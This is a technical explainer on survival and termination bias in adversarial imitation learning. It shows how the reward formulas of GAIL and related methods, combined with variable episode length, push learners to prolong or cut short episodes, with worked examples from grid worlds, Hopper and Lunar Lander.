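# Survival and termination bias in the rewards of adversarial imitation learning

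## Imitation with a classifier as the source of reward

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a program, the learner, to copy an expert's behaviour. A classifier learns to distinguish recordings of the expert from the learner's attempts at a task, and the learner earns more reward when the classifier scores its behaviour as more like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran such a method on a simulated one-legged robot with an untrained classifier that returned 0.5 for every input. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score without any information from the expert. This result came from the formula that converts the classifier's output into reward, combined with the fact that the robot's episodes end when it falls.

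### States, rewards and the end of an episode

The learner acts in a sequence of steps. At step t it observes a state s_t (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a_t (the forces to apply at them), and the simulator produces the next state. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to whatever ends it. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer also writes a reward function r(s,a), which gives a number for every step, and the learner adjusts its policy to maximise the expected return:

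R = r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

Episodes stop for two quite different reasons. Termination is an end that the task itself causes: the robot falls, or the arm reaches its target. Truncation is an end that comes only from a time limit, which experimenters set because they cannot wait for ever. (Usage varies at the edges. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a library of standard test environments, also counts a robot that wanders out of bounds as truncation, and counts a time limit as termination if it belongs to the definition of the task.)

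The distinction matters because of how learning algorithms estimate value, meaning the return still to come from a given state. They build the estimate for one state partly out of their own estimate for the next. A robot that ran out of time could have gone on walking, so the algorithm should add the estimated value of the next state. A robot that fell has no next state worth counting. In the code that Gymnasium recommends, the target for the estimate is

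r + γ · (1 − terminated) · V(next state)

where "terminated" equals 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. Before version 0.26 the library's interface returned a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending, and a good deal of code therefore treated running out of time like falling over.

The factor (1 − terminated) encodes the convention that the learner receives no reward after termination. Kostrikov and colleagues make this convention explicit by adding an absorbing state, which the learner enters at termination and can never leave, and in which every step gives zero reward. This turns a finite episode into an endless one with the same return, so the same formulas apply to both. The zero usually does no harm when a designer writes the rewards, because the designer can choose the other rewards with it in mind. Imitation algorithms have often kept the zero without stating it, even though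 their other rewards come from a classifier and nobody chose them to fit. Kostrikov and colleagues propose to fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too.

### The training loop

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action the expert took in each recorded state. It needs a lot of data, because small errors carry the learner into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then training a policy on it, but many of its algorithms run a full course of reinforcement learning inside every round of inference.

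Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a more direct method, now generally called GAIL. Its target is the expert's occupancy, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy also has the expert's policy. GAIL tries to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a measure of difference that is zero only when they coincide. It does this without ever computing either occupancy, in a loop:

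1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator D, a neural network that takes a state-action pair and returns the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. The update pushes D up on the expert's pairs and down on the learner's.
3. Convert D into a reward for each pair that the learner produced.
4. Improve the policy on those rewards by reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy.
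5. Go back to the first step with the new policy and the new discriminator.

The task's true reward appears nowhere in the loop. Ho and Ermon used it only to train the experts and to score the learners afterwards. On most of the harder physics simulations among their nine tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even from small sets of recordings, and nearly always beat behavioural cloning and two older methods. (Reacher, a simple arm, was an exception: behavioural cloning needed less data there.)

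Researchers have since replaced almost every component of the method but kept its basic structure. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) still describe it as a cycle of running the policy, training a classifier, and assigning rewards to improve the policy. They add that most of the effort has gone into the classifier and rather little into converting its output into reward. Survival and termination bias arise in that conversion.

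GAIL takes its design from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator, for example, learns to produce images that a classifier cannot distinguish from real photographs. Those networks adjust the generator directly by backpropagating through the classifier. GAIL instead uses the classifier's output to give the policy a reward at each step, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those rewards. This difference matters because an image generator gets one score per image and the experimenter fixes the number of images, whereas a policy collects a sum of rewards over an episode and its actions help determine how many rewards are in that sum.

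Ho and Ermon's original derivation does not draw attention to this, because it assumes endless, discounted episodes. But their experiments included Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes can end at any moment.

### What the discriminator estimates

Suppose that the policy stays fixed while D trains for as long as it needs. Scale both occupancies so that each sums to one. For a single state-action pair, training then maximises

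ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy of that pair and ρ_π the learner's. The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), and it equals zero at

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The logit of D, log D − log(1 − D), therefore equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). An output of 0.9 means the pair is nine times as common in the expert's behaviour as in the learner's, and an output of 0.1 means the reverse.

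These are shares, not counts. The imitation library, an open-source collection of imitation-learning algorithms, fills each training batch with equal numbers of learner and expert samples, regardless of episode length. If the learner's episodes had the same mixture of pairs as the expert's but were half as long, the best possible D would still be 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator compares what happens during episodes but does not directly measure their length.

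Once the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 1/2 for every pair. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why GAIL's discriminator cannot serve as a lasting description of the expert's goal. The untrained classifier in the Hopper experiment also outputs a constant 1/2, so the rewards are the same in both cases and depend only on the choice of formula.

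### Three formulas for the reward

Three reward formulas dominate the literature on the bias. The positive reward, −log(1 − D), comes from GAIL and is above zero for every D between 0 and 1. The negative reward, log D, is below zero over the same range. The logit reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the sum of the other two and can take either sign. It comes from the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) of Fu and colleagues, who wanted a reward function that would still work after the environment's physics changed. The values below use natural logarithms.

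| D | ρ_E/ρ_π for the optimal D | Positive reward | Negative reward | Logit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Every column rises with D, so each formula gives the higher reward to whichever of two state-action pairs looks more like the expert's. But the sign of the reward depends on the formula. The positive reward is slightly above zero even for behaviour nine times more typical of the learner than of the expert, and the negative reward is slightly below zero even when that ratio is reversed.

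The curves also differ in shape. The positive reward is almost flat where D is low and steep where D is high, so it mostly distinguishes good imitation from very good. The negative reward has the opposite pattern, so it mostly distinguishes bad imitation from very bad. The logit reward is, by definition, linear in the logit.

Each of these rewards has a theoretical justification. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a comparison that took more than 500,000 training runs, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note that maximising any of them amounts to minimising some divergence between the learner's occupancy and the expert's, provided all episodes have the same length.

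Papers disagree about the history of the negative reward. Orsini and colleagues call it a natural choice that they had not seen in earlier work. Three years before, Kostrikov and colleagues had described it as common for tasks with a penalty on every step. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, attributes both the positive and the negative formula to GAIL. Notation probably explains part of the disagreement.

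Some papers define D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, and others as the probability that it came from the learner. Ho and Ermon's paper uses the learner's probability, and the policy minimises the cost log D. A reader who mistakes that D for the expert's probability, and the cost for a reward, gets the negative reward log D, which the paper does not use. Notes in the code of the imitation library explain the conversion. Replacing D with 1 − D makes the cost log(1 − D), and changing the sign turns that cost into the reward −log(1 − D).

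Some papers are internally inconsistent. Kostrikov and colleagues state the training objective with D as the probability that a sample came from the learner, but the reward formulas with D as the probability that it came from the expert. Fu and colleagues give the logit reward opposite signs in their background section and their algorithm, although a high D indicates the expert in both. Most cases can be resolved by checking that the reward increases as behaviour becomes more expert-like. From here on, D is the probability that a sample came from the expert.

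### Tasks where long episodes are good, and tasks where short ones are

Whether an always-positive reward does damage depends on what an early ending means in the task. In Hopper, the robot earns its true reward by hopping forward fast, and the episode terminates if it gets into a bad pose, so a long episode is a sign of success. Orsini and colleagues found the same link between length and quality in five of their ten tasks: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, Humanoid, and a task in which a robot hand turns a pen and the episode ends if the hand drops it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call such tasks survival-based.

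In other tasks, the episode ends because the learner has completed the task, so shorter episodes are better. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and Jena and colleagues used small grid worlds in which the learner walks to a green square. Wang describes the typical true reward for such a task as a large reward at the goal and a small penalty for every step before it. This is nearly the opposite of the survival bonus that walking robots get.

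The division does not cover every task. Some tasks can end in either success or failure, as when a robot must pick up a glass and may break it, so the length of an episode indicates little about its quality. In others, every episode has the same length. Jena and colleagues list the running robot Cheetah with Hopper among the survival tasks, but the documentation for the imitation library gives HalfCheetah, the standard version, as an example of a task with a naturally fixed horizon. The robot runs until the time limit, and its actions cannot change when the episode ends.

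Designers let episodes end early to speed up training, since the learner then spends no time in states where the outcome is already certain, such as lying on the ground. The drawback, according to the documentation of the imitation library, is that somebody must write the termination condition by hand, and the condition then carries information about what the task rewards. The documentation's examples are CartPole, where the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, and MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, because a constant positive reward per step is enough to favour keeping the pole up, and a constant negative one is enough to favour reaching the hilltop soon.

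## Why a constant added to every step changes the best policy

*DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward-learning algorithms, includes two tasks that isolate the effect of a constant reward. Both use the same three states. The learner can move between two of them until the time limit, or enter the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns +1, so the best policy is never to enter the third state. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so the best policy is to enter it immediately. Rewards from a discriminator vary from step to step, but they also contain a constant, which can be separated out with a little algebra.

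### Length times average

Let T be the number of live steps in an episode, and suppose that the learner earns nothing after termination. The expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a) over all live state-action pairs. The occupancies in that sum add up to the expected discounted length:

M(π) = E[1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)] = (1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ)

Dividing the return by M(π) gives an average reward per live step, r̄(π), in which later steps weigh less. So

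R(π) = M(π) × r̄(π)

Now add a constant c to the reward of every live step. The average rises by c and the length stays the same, so the return rises by c·M(π). The positive reward at D = 1/2 is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes log 2 a natural constant to try. With a discount factor of 0.99 it adds the following amounts:

| Live steps | M(π) | Return added by c = log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 6.6 |
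| 100 | 63.4 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 69.3 |

These amounts can reverse a preference. Take a policy that finishes in 10 steps with an average reward of 1, and another that takes 100 steps with an average of 0.1. Their returns are 9.6 and 6.3, so the short policy is better. Adding log 2 to the reward at every step raises the returns to 16.2 and 50.3, and any constant above 0.06 puts the long policy ahead. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number would not change the order.

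There is another way to read the same formula. Since M(π) = (1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), the extra return is

c·M(π) = c/(1 − γ) − E[γ^T] · c/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is what the learner would lose if it received no constant and instead incurred a penalty of c/(1 − γ) at termination. For c = log 2, the penalty is 69.3. If the constant is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus of the same size. Discounting reduces the effect of a distant termination, so going from 10 to 100 live steps adds 37 to the return, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 25.

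The constant is harmless only if every policy open to the learner has the same M(π). Tasks with a fixed horizon meet this condition, and the theory of imitation learning often assumes one. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write the undiscounted return as T times an average, explicitly assuming that all episodes have the same length. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, give the discounted version, where the factor depends only on γ and the horizon. Tasks that never end also meet the condition, since M(π) is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. So do tasks that end with the same probability p at every step whatever the learner does, where M(π) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). A task that ends when a robot falls over does not, because the chance of falling depends on how the robot moves.

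(A constant can cause trouble even where it leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that never ends, an average reward of 0.69 puts about 69 into the value of every state, and the learner has to estimate small differences between states on top of that. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) treats a large common offset as harmful for this kind of task and subtracts a running estimate of the average reward to reduce it. That is a problem of estimation. In a task that can end early, a perfect estimator would still find the wrong policy.)

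### Why the discriminator does not correct the constant

One might expect the discriminator to notice that the learner's episodes have become too long and to lower the reward. But equal-sized training batches carry no information about length. Written out, the optimal logit is

log(ρ_E/ρ_π) − log(M(π_E)/M(π))

with both occupancies unscaled. The second term is the part that equal batches remove. For a learner with the right mixture of behaviour but half the expert's expected discounted length, batches in proportion to length would give D = 2/3 everywhere and so register the shortfall, where equal batches give 1/2.

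The discriminator does respond indirectly, because a learner that prolongs an episode usually does things the expert never did, and D decreases for those pairs. But the positive reward can only fall towards zero, which is also what the learner gets after termination, so the extra steps are never worse than stopping, however unlike the expert they are. The negative reward has the opposite problem, since even a very expert-like step is never better than having already stopped.

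Ho and Ermon prove that, in the version of their problem without regularisation, the learner ends up with exactly the expert's occupancy. How can that be true if the reward is biased? Their proof works in an endless process, where every valid occupancy satisfies a conservation law:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p_0(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a} P(s|s′,a) ρ(s′,a)

Here p_0 is the distribution of starting states and P gives the probability of each next state. The expected discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from the previous step. Summing over all states gives total = 1 + γ · total, so the total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, or 100 when γ = 0.99.

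An episode that terminates satisfies the law only if we count the absorbing state. A policy that terminates after 10 steps has 9.56 units of occupancy in live states and 90.44 in the absorbing state. Most implementations record only the live steps and so discard the 90.44. The remaining occupancy, M(π), differs from policy to policy.

The proof also shows why the theory leaves the constant undetermined. The learned costs (a cost is a reward with its sign changed) are Lagrange multipliers for the constraints ρ_π = ρ_E, one for each state-action pair. They affect the problem only through the sum of (ρ_π − ρ_E) × cost. Adding k to every cost changes that sum by k times the difference between the totals of ρ_π and ρ_E, which is zero as long as both totals are 1/(1 − γ). For the practical algorithm, Ho and Ermon add a regulariser that allows only negative costs, and so only positive rewards. In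 an endless process, restricting the sign cannot favour one policy over another, so they had no reason to worry about the restriction.

Without the absorbing state, the difference between the totals is M(π) − M(π_E), so the constant acts as a reward or penalty on episode length. A method that learned the constant properly would lower the reward for each step when the learner's episodes ran longer than the expert's and raise it when they ran shorter. In the standard formulas, the constant's value is instead a by-product of the algebra.

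The endless-process identity is still standard in recent work. Chirra and colleagues use it to replace the return with an average reward times 1/(1 − γ). In their physics simulations, they fix every episode at 1,000 steps, so the length is the same for all policies. They let episode length vary in Minatar, a set of small arcade games, because fixing it made performance significantly worse. The return for those games therefore contains M(π).

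### The same divergence allows any constant

If each reward formula minimises some divergence between the learner and the expert, the divergence might be expected to settle the constant. It does not. An f-divergence is a measure of difference between two distributions built from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. With both occupancies scaled to sum to one, and u = ρ_E/ρ_π for each pair, it is

E_π[f(u)] = Σ ρ_π · f(ρ_E/ρ_π)

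To find the reward, ask how this sum changes when the learner visits one pair slightly more often. The derivative of ρ_π · f(ρ_E/ρ_π) with respect to ρ_π is f(u) − u·f′(u). The learner lowers the divergence by moving towards pairs where this number is small, so the matching reward is its negative:

r(u) = u·f′(u) − f(u)

Replacing f(u) with f(u) + c(u − 1) adds c·E_π[u − 1] to the divergence. This term is c times the difference between the two totals, which is zero because both totals are one. The divergence is therefore unchanged, but the reward increases by u·c − c(u − 1) = c at every step.

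Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, treats the freedom to add c(u − 1) to f as a redundancy in the notation and removes it by requiring f′(1) = 0. This makes the reward for a perfect match zero, since u·f′(u) − f(u) equals f′(1) when u = 1. Shannon mentions in passing that it also keeps the divergence non-negative for functions whose totals differ, as occupancies do when episodes have different lengths. If these occupancies are left unscaled, adding c(u − 1) to f changes the divergence by c·(M(π_E) − M(π)). Minimising the divergence then includes maximising c·M(π), which is the survival bonus.

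The constants in the usual formulas can now be read off. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in Ho and Ermon's scaling,

f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)

The slope is f′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)), which is zero at u = 1. Substituting into the rule and cancelling gives

r(u) = log(1 + u) − log 2

An optimal discriminator has 1 − D = 1/(1 + u), so this reward is −log(1 − D) − log 2. GAIL's usual positive reward, −log(1 − D), is larger by log 2 on every step, which adds up to 69.3 over a long episode at a discount factor of 0.99. Ho and Ermon write that their classification loss equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence "up to a constant shift", and this log 2 is part of that shift.

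Reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's behaviour. The obvious function for it is f(u) = −log u, for which the rule gives log u − 1, the logit reward minus 1. This −1 appears when Ghasemipour and colleagues show that AIRL minimises reverse KL. They drop it, explaining in a footnote that it contributes only a constant if the horizon is fixed or the probability of termination never changes. In other tasks it matters a good deal, because a learner that matched the expert perfectly would earn −1 per step with it and 0 without it. A reward of −1 is a stronger incentive to quit than the −0.69 of the negative reward. Choosing f(u) = −log u + u − 1 instead gives the plain logit, which is zero at a match. That is a sensible choice of constant, but any other would also be consistent with reverse KL.

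The negative reward fits the same pattern. Chirra and colleagues list it under an unnamed f-divergence, but Shannon's catalogue includes that divergence as the "softened" reverse KL, which is the KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two distributions to the expert's. If the function that defines the divergence has a slope of zero at 1, the reward is log D + log 2 after division by Shannon's scaling factor of 2. The usual formula omits the log 2, so when the two distributions match, the reward is as far below zero as GAIL's is above it. The logit reward is the sum of these two rewards, so the constants cancel.

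When the policy closely matches the expert, nearly all of the difference between the positive and negative rewards is due to the constant. For a logit ℓ near zero, the positive reward is approximately log 2 + ℓ/2 and the negative reward is approximately −log 2 + ℓ/2, so both respond equally to small improvements in imitation. This agrees with a general result in Shannon's report that all f-divergences coincide up to scale for distributions that are close together. Switching from one reward to the other late in training would therefore change the reward for each step by about 1.39 and very little else.

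The constant caused no such problem in the image generators on which GAIL's design is based. Backpropagation adjusts a generator using the slope of its score, and adding a constant doesn't change that slope. Shannon notes that the extra term in f makes no difference to this kind of training, although it may change the variance of the estimates under REINFORCE, a basic method for learning from rewards alone. Imitation learners also learn from rewards alone, and when episodes vary in length, the constant changes the objective as well as the variance.

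### What a perfect imitator earns

The same ratio u gives a ceiling on the average reward. When D is optimal, the positive reward is log(1 + u), the negative reward is log u − log(1 + u), and the logit reward is log u. All three are concave functions of u, meaning that their graphs bend downwards. For such a function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). And the average of u over the learner's behaviour is

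E_π[u] = Σ ρ_π · (ρ_E/ρ_π) = Σ ρ_E = 1

or less than 1 if the expert does things that the learner never does. All three functions increase with u, so the average reward cannot exceed the value at u = 1:

- positive reward: r̄(π) ≤ log 2
- negative reward: r̄(π) ≤ −log 2
- logit reward: r̄(π) = −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) ≤ 0

Each maximum occurs only when u = 1 for every pair, which is a perfect match. All three formulas are therefore correct when judged by average reward per step, because no policy has a higher average than exact imitation. The problem arises when this average is multiplied by M(π).

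If an expert finishes a task in 10 steps, a perfect imitator has a return of 6.6 under the positive reward. A learner that stays alive for 100 steps can imitate the expert poorly and still get a higher return, because it collects rewards for much longer. It overtakes the perfect imitator with an average of 0.105 per step, about 15% of the maximum, which corresponds to D being about 0.1 throughout.

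Under the negative reward, a perfect imitator of an expert who survives for 1,000 steps gets a return of −69.3. A learner that falls after 10 steps gets a higher return unless its average reward is below −7.2, which would require D to be around 0.0007 at every step.

With an optimal discriminator, the logit reward is zero when the learner matches the expert and negative on average when it does not. An imperfect learner therefore loses reward on average with each step, and it can reduce the loss by ending the episode sooner as well as by imitating better. The incentive to end the episode weakens as the KL divergence between the learner and the expert shrinks.

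These averages hold once the discriminator has caught up with the policy. D stays fixed during a policy update, so a learner can briefly average more than log 2 by concentrating on pairs with a high D. The next discriminator update lowers D on those pairs, but no similar update counteracts changes in episode length.

Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), gives an extreme example. The obvious choice of f is f(u) = u log u, and the rule then gives r(u) = u. Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that this reward averages 1 for every policy once D is optimal. They conclude that it offers no training signal and design a different reward for that divergence. Their conclusion depends on a fixed horizon. If episodes can end early, the return is M(π) × 1, so a policy's return depends only on how long its episodes last.

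### Circling for bonuses: the precedent in reward shaping

This problem had appeared in reinforcement learning two decades before, in work on reward shaping. Shaping adds rewards to a task to guide a learner that would otherwise take too long to find the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used shaping to teach a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a particular place. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

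*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of four states that has a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the one that reaches the goal, which gives +100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move that doesn't reach the goal. These moves now give +2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of +1. Without discounting, the learner gets the most reward by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

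The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which asked what extra rewards a designer can safely add. Their answer is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. In the four-state example the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. Forward moves still gain 3, but backward moves now lose 3, and a round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the bonus.

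The reason is that the bonuses cancel along any path. Adding up γ^t · F over an episode, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Only the two ends survive:

γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the absorbing state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(starting state), which no policy can change. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, including suboptimal ones. Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that any other kind of addition may make the learner's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless one makes a further assumption about the task, such as a fixed horizon.

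Kostrikov and colleagues remark in a footnote that the looping they expect from a positive imitation reward already appears in the work of Ng and colleagues. The bicycle's designers added their bonus deliberately and could see it in their reward function, whereas the imitation learner's bonus comes with a formula chosen for other reasons.

A constant bonus c on every move between live states can be written as a potential, but the final move must then earn a much larger bonus. Suppose the potential Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every live state and zero in the absorbing state. A move between live states earns γΦ − Φ = c, while the move into the absorbing state earns c/(1 − γ). For c = log 2 and γ = 0.99, the learner gets 0.69 on each ordinary step and 69.3 on the last one. The final reward equals the discounted sum of the bonuses the learner would have received from that step on if the episode had never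 ended, so it exactly offsets what the learner loses by terminating. GAIL's positive reward includes the 0.69 per step but not the 69.3 at the end.

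## Positive rewards that prolong episodes and negative rewards that cut them short

A policy's return is its expected discounted length, M(π), times its average reward per live step, so both biases can be defined exactly. Suppose the same discriminator scores the expert's policy and another policy, and the other policy has a lower average reward per step, which makes it the worse imitation, but a higher return. Only a difference in length can explain this. The reward has a survival bias in that task if the other policy's M(π) is greater than the expert's, and a termination bias if it is smaller.

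The positive reward can therefore cause only survival bias, because when every reward is above zero, a rival with shorter episodes and a lower average reward must have a lower return. By the same reasoning, the negative reward can cause only termination bias, which Wang calls penalty bias.

### A detour before the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task with three states: s1, s2 and a goal that ends the episode. The learner can only move from s1 to s2, but from s2 it can move to the goal or back to s1. The expert goes from s1 to s2 to the goal, which takes two steps. Another policy returns to s1 once before finishing (s1, s2, s1, s2, goal), which takes four.

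Suppose that the rival is the current learner and that the discriminator has trained to its optimum. D for each move is then the expert's share of that move divided by the sum of the two shares:

| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of rival's steps | D | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| s2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | log 3 = 1.099 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

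(These shares ignore discounting. Including it, with γ = 0.99, changes the 2/3 to 0.669 and leaves the rest alone.) The returns are

- expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- rival: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The rival has the higher discounted return although its average reward is lower, at 0.62 per discounted step against the expert's 0.89. The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The base doesn't affect their ratio, so the comparison has the same result.

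The discriminator has ranked the three moves correctly, but the backward move's reward of zero does not lower the rival's return. Reaching the goal two steps later lowers that return by 0.02 through discounting, while repeating the first move adds another 0.68.

The detour is a mistake only if the reward for moving from s1 to s2 is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99 that factor is about 0.02, but the actual ratio of the rewards is 0.63. The condition holds only if γ is below about 0.73, at which point a reward ten steps away would count for less than 5% of its value.

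Further training does not remove the problem. If the learner goes back k times on average before finishing, the move from s1 to s2 still makes up half of its steps, so D stays at 1/2 and every repetition earns log 2. As moves to the goal become rarer, their reward rises to log(k + 2), but this growth is slow and no other reward changes. With γ = 0.99 and shares of steps computed without discounting, another detour stops being worthwhile only when log(k + 2) exceeds about 34.5, which requires an average of roughly 10¹⁵ detours per episode.

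A learner that began as a perfect imitator would also stop being one. Both of the expert's moves would then earn log 2, for a return of 1.38, but adding one detour would raise the return to 2.05, even if the backward move earned nothing.

### The threshold at 0.618

Jena and colleagues extend the argument to an expert path of any length p. They replace the discriminator with an idealised "oracle" that gives a fixed reward R for the expert's action in each state and zero for any other action. Their learner follows the expert for p − 1 steps, then alternates for ever between a wrong action and a right one instead of finishing.

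The first p − 1 steps are the same for both, so they drop out of the comparison. From there, finishing earns R immediately, and alternating earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Alternating is at least as good as finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, which is equivalent to γ² + γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. Neither R nor p affects this threshold. At γ = 0.99, alternating forever is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

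A single loop is enough to beat finishing immediately at the same threshold as an endless one, since making one wrong move, one right move and then finishing earns γR + γ²R instead of R. The three-state task has a higher threshold of 0.73 because finishing earns log 3 there and the repeated move earns only log 2. The idealised oracle gives nothing for wrong actions, which is as strict as a positive formula can be. A real discriminator gives some reward for near misses, which makes looping more attractive.

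The argument depends more on the premise that a single right action undoes a wrong one. In many tasks, getting back takes longer. If the learner needs m unrewarded steps before it can repeat one rewarded step, the condition becomes γ^m + γ^(m+1) ≥ 1. At γ = 0.99 this holds for every m up to 68, so repeating the step can be worthwhile even when getting back takes many steps. The argument fails if the learner cannot get back. With continuous actions, however, it may not need to, because it can stay close to the expert's states by taking very small actions, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out.

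The grid-world results of Jena and colleagues fit this argument. Their expert needed about ten steps per episode, but learners trained with the positive reward reached the time limit in all five grid worlds and almost never completed a task.

### Hovering in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down gently between two flags, is a less artificial test. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) trained GAIL with the positive reward on ten demonstrations by a human pilot who averaged 254 on the task's true reward. They used three versions of the task, which differ in what ends an episode. They also tried Kostrikov and colleagues' correction, which adds a learned reward for the absorbing state.

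| Version | What ends an episode | GAIL | GAIL with absorbing-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | landing, crashing or flying out of view | 258 | 271 |
| Goal-terminal | landing only | −7 | 110 |
| No-terminal | time limit only | unclear | not applicable |

In the no-terminal version, GAIL learned to land from some starting conditions but hovered at the goal from others. This cannot be survival bias as defined above, although Wang and colleagues call it that, because every episode in that version has the same length. Their measurements suggest another cause. Once the lander was on the ground, GAIL's learned reward favoured switching the engines off over other actions by only a small margin, so the learner had little incentive to stay there.

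The tables in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* give conflicting scores for that version. The main table lists 170 for GAIL and −69 for a variant whose reward stays between 0 and 1, but the appendix swaps the two numbers.

The goal-terminal version is the better test because only a landing can stop the positive rewards. GAIL's score fell from 258 to −7, and the bounded variant's from 251 to 4. This fits survival bias, but part of the fall probably has another cause. In the default version a crash ends the episode, so the survival bonus teaches the learner not to crash, whereas in the goal-terminal version a crashed lander keeps collecting rewards. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the low-scoring learners were hovering or had crashed.

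Landing ends the episode in the default version too, yet GAIL landed as well as the pilot did. A positive reward evidently does not always lead to hovering, even where hovering would prolong the episode.

The strongest evidence is the difference between the two columns for the goal-terminal version. The absorbing-state reward changes the value of an episode's ending but not the spacecraft or the demonstrations, and it raised GAIL's score from −7 to 110 and the bounded variant's from 4 to 186. A wrong value for the ending therefore explains a good part of the failure, although scores still varied widely between evaluation runs (a standard deviation of 119 for GAIL).

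The paper's own method scored higher, at 261. It multiplies the GAIL reward by a second score that is high only for state-action pairs resembling the expert's recordings, which reduces the reward for hovering. The paper describes this as only a partial solution. All the adversarial methods it tested, including its own, alternated between landing and partial hovering during training, which it tentatively attributes to a reward that never goes below zero.

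### When quitting is cheaper than continuing

Kostrikov and colleagues write that similar reasoning explains why the negative reward fails in tasks that require survival, but do not work through it. In the simplest case, a robot learns from an expert that walks for N steps. The robot can walk like the expert, or fall over on its first step and end the episode.

With a perfect classifier, the agent would never choose to fall. The expert never falls, so D for the fall would be 0 and the reward would be log 0, or minus infinity, which is lower than the total reward for any amount of walking.

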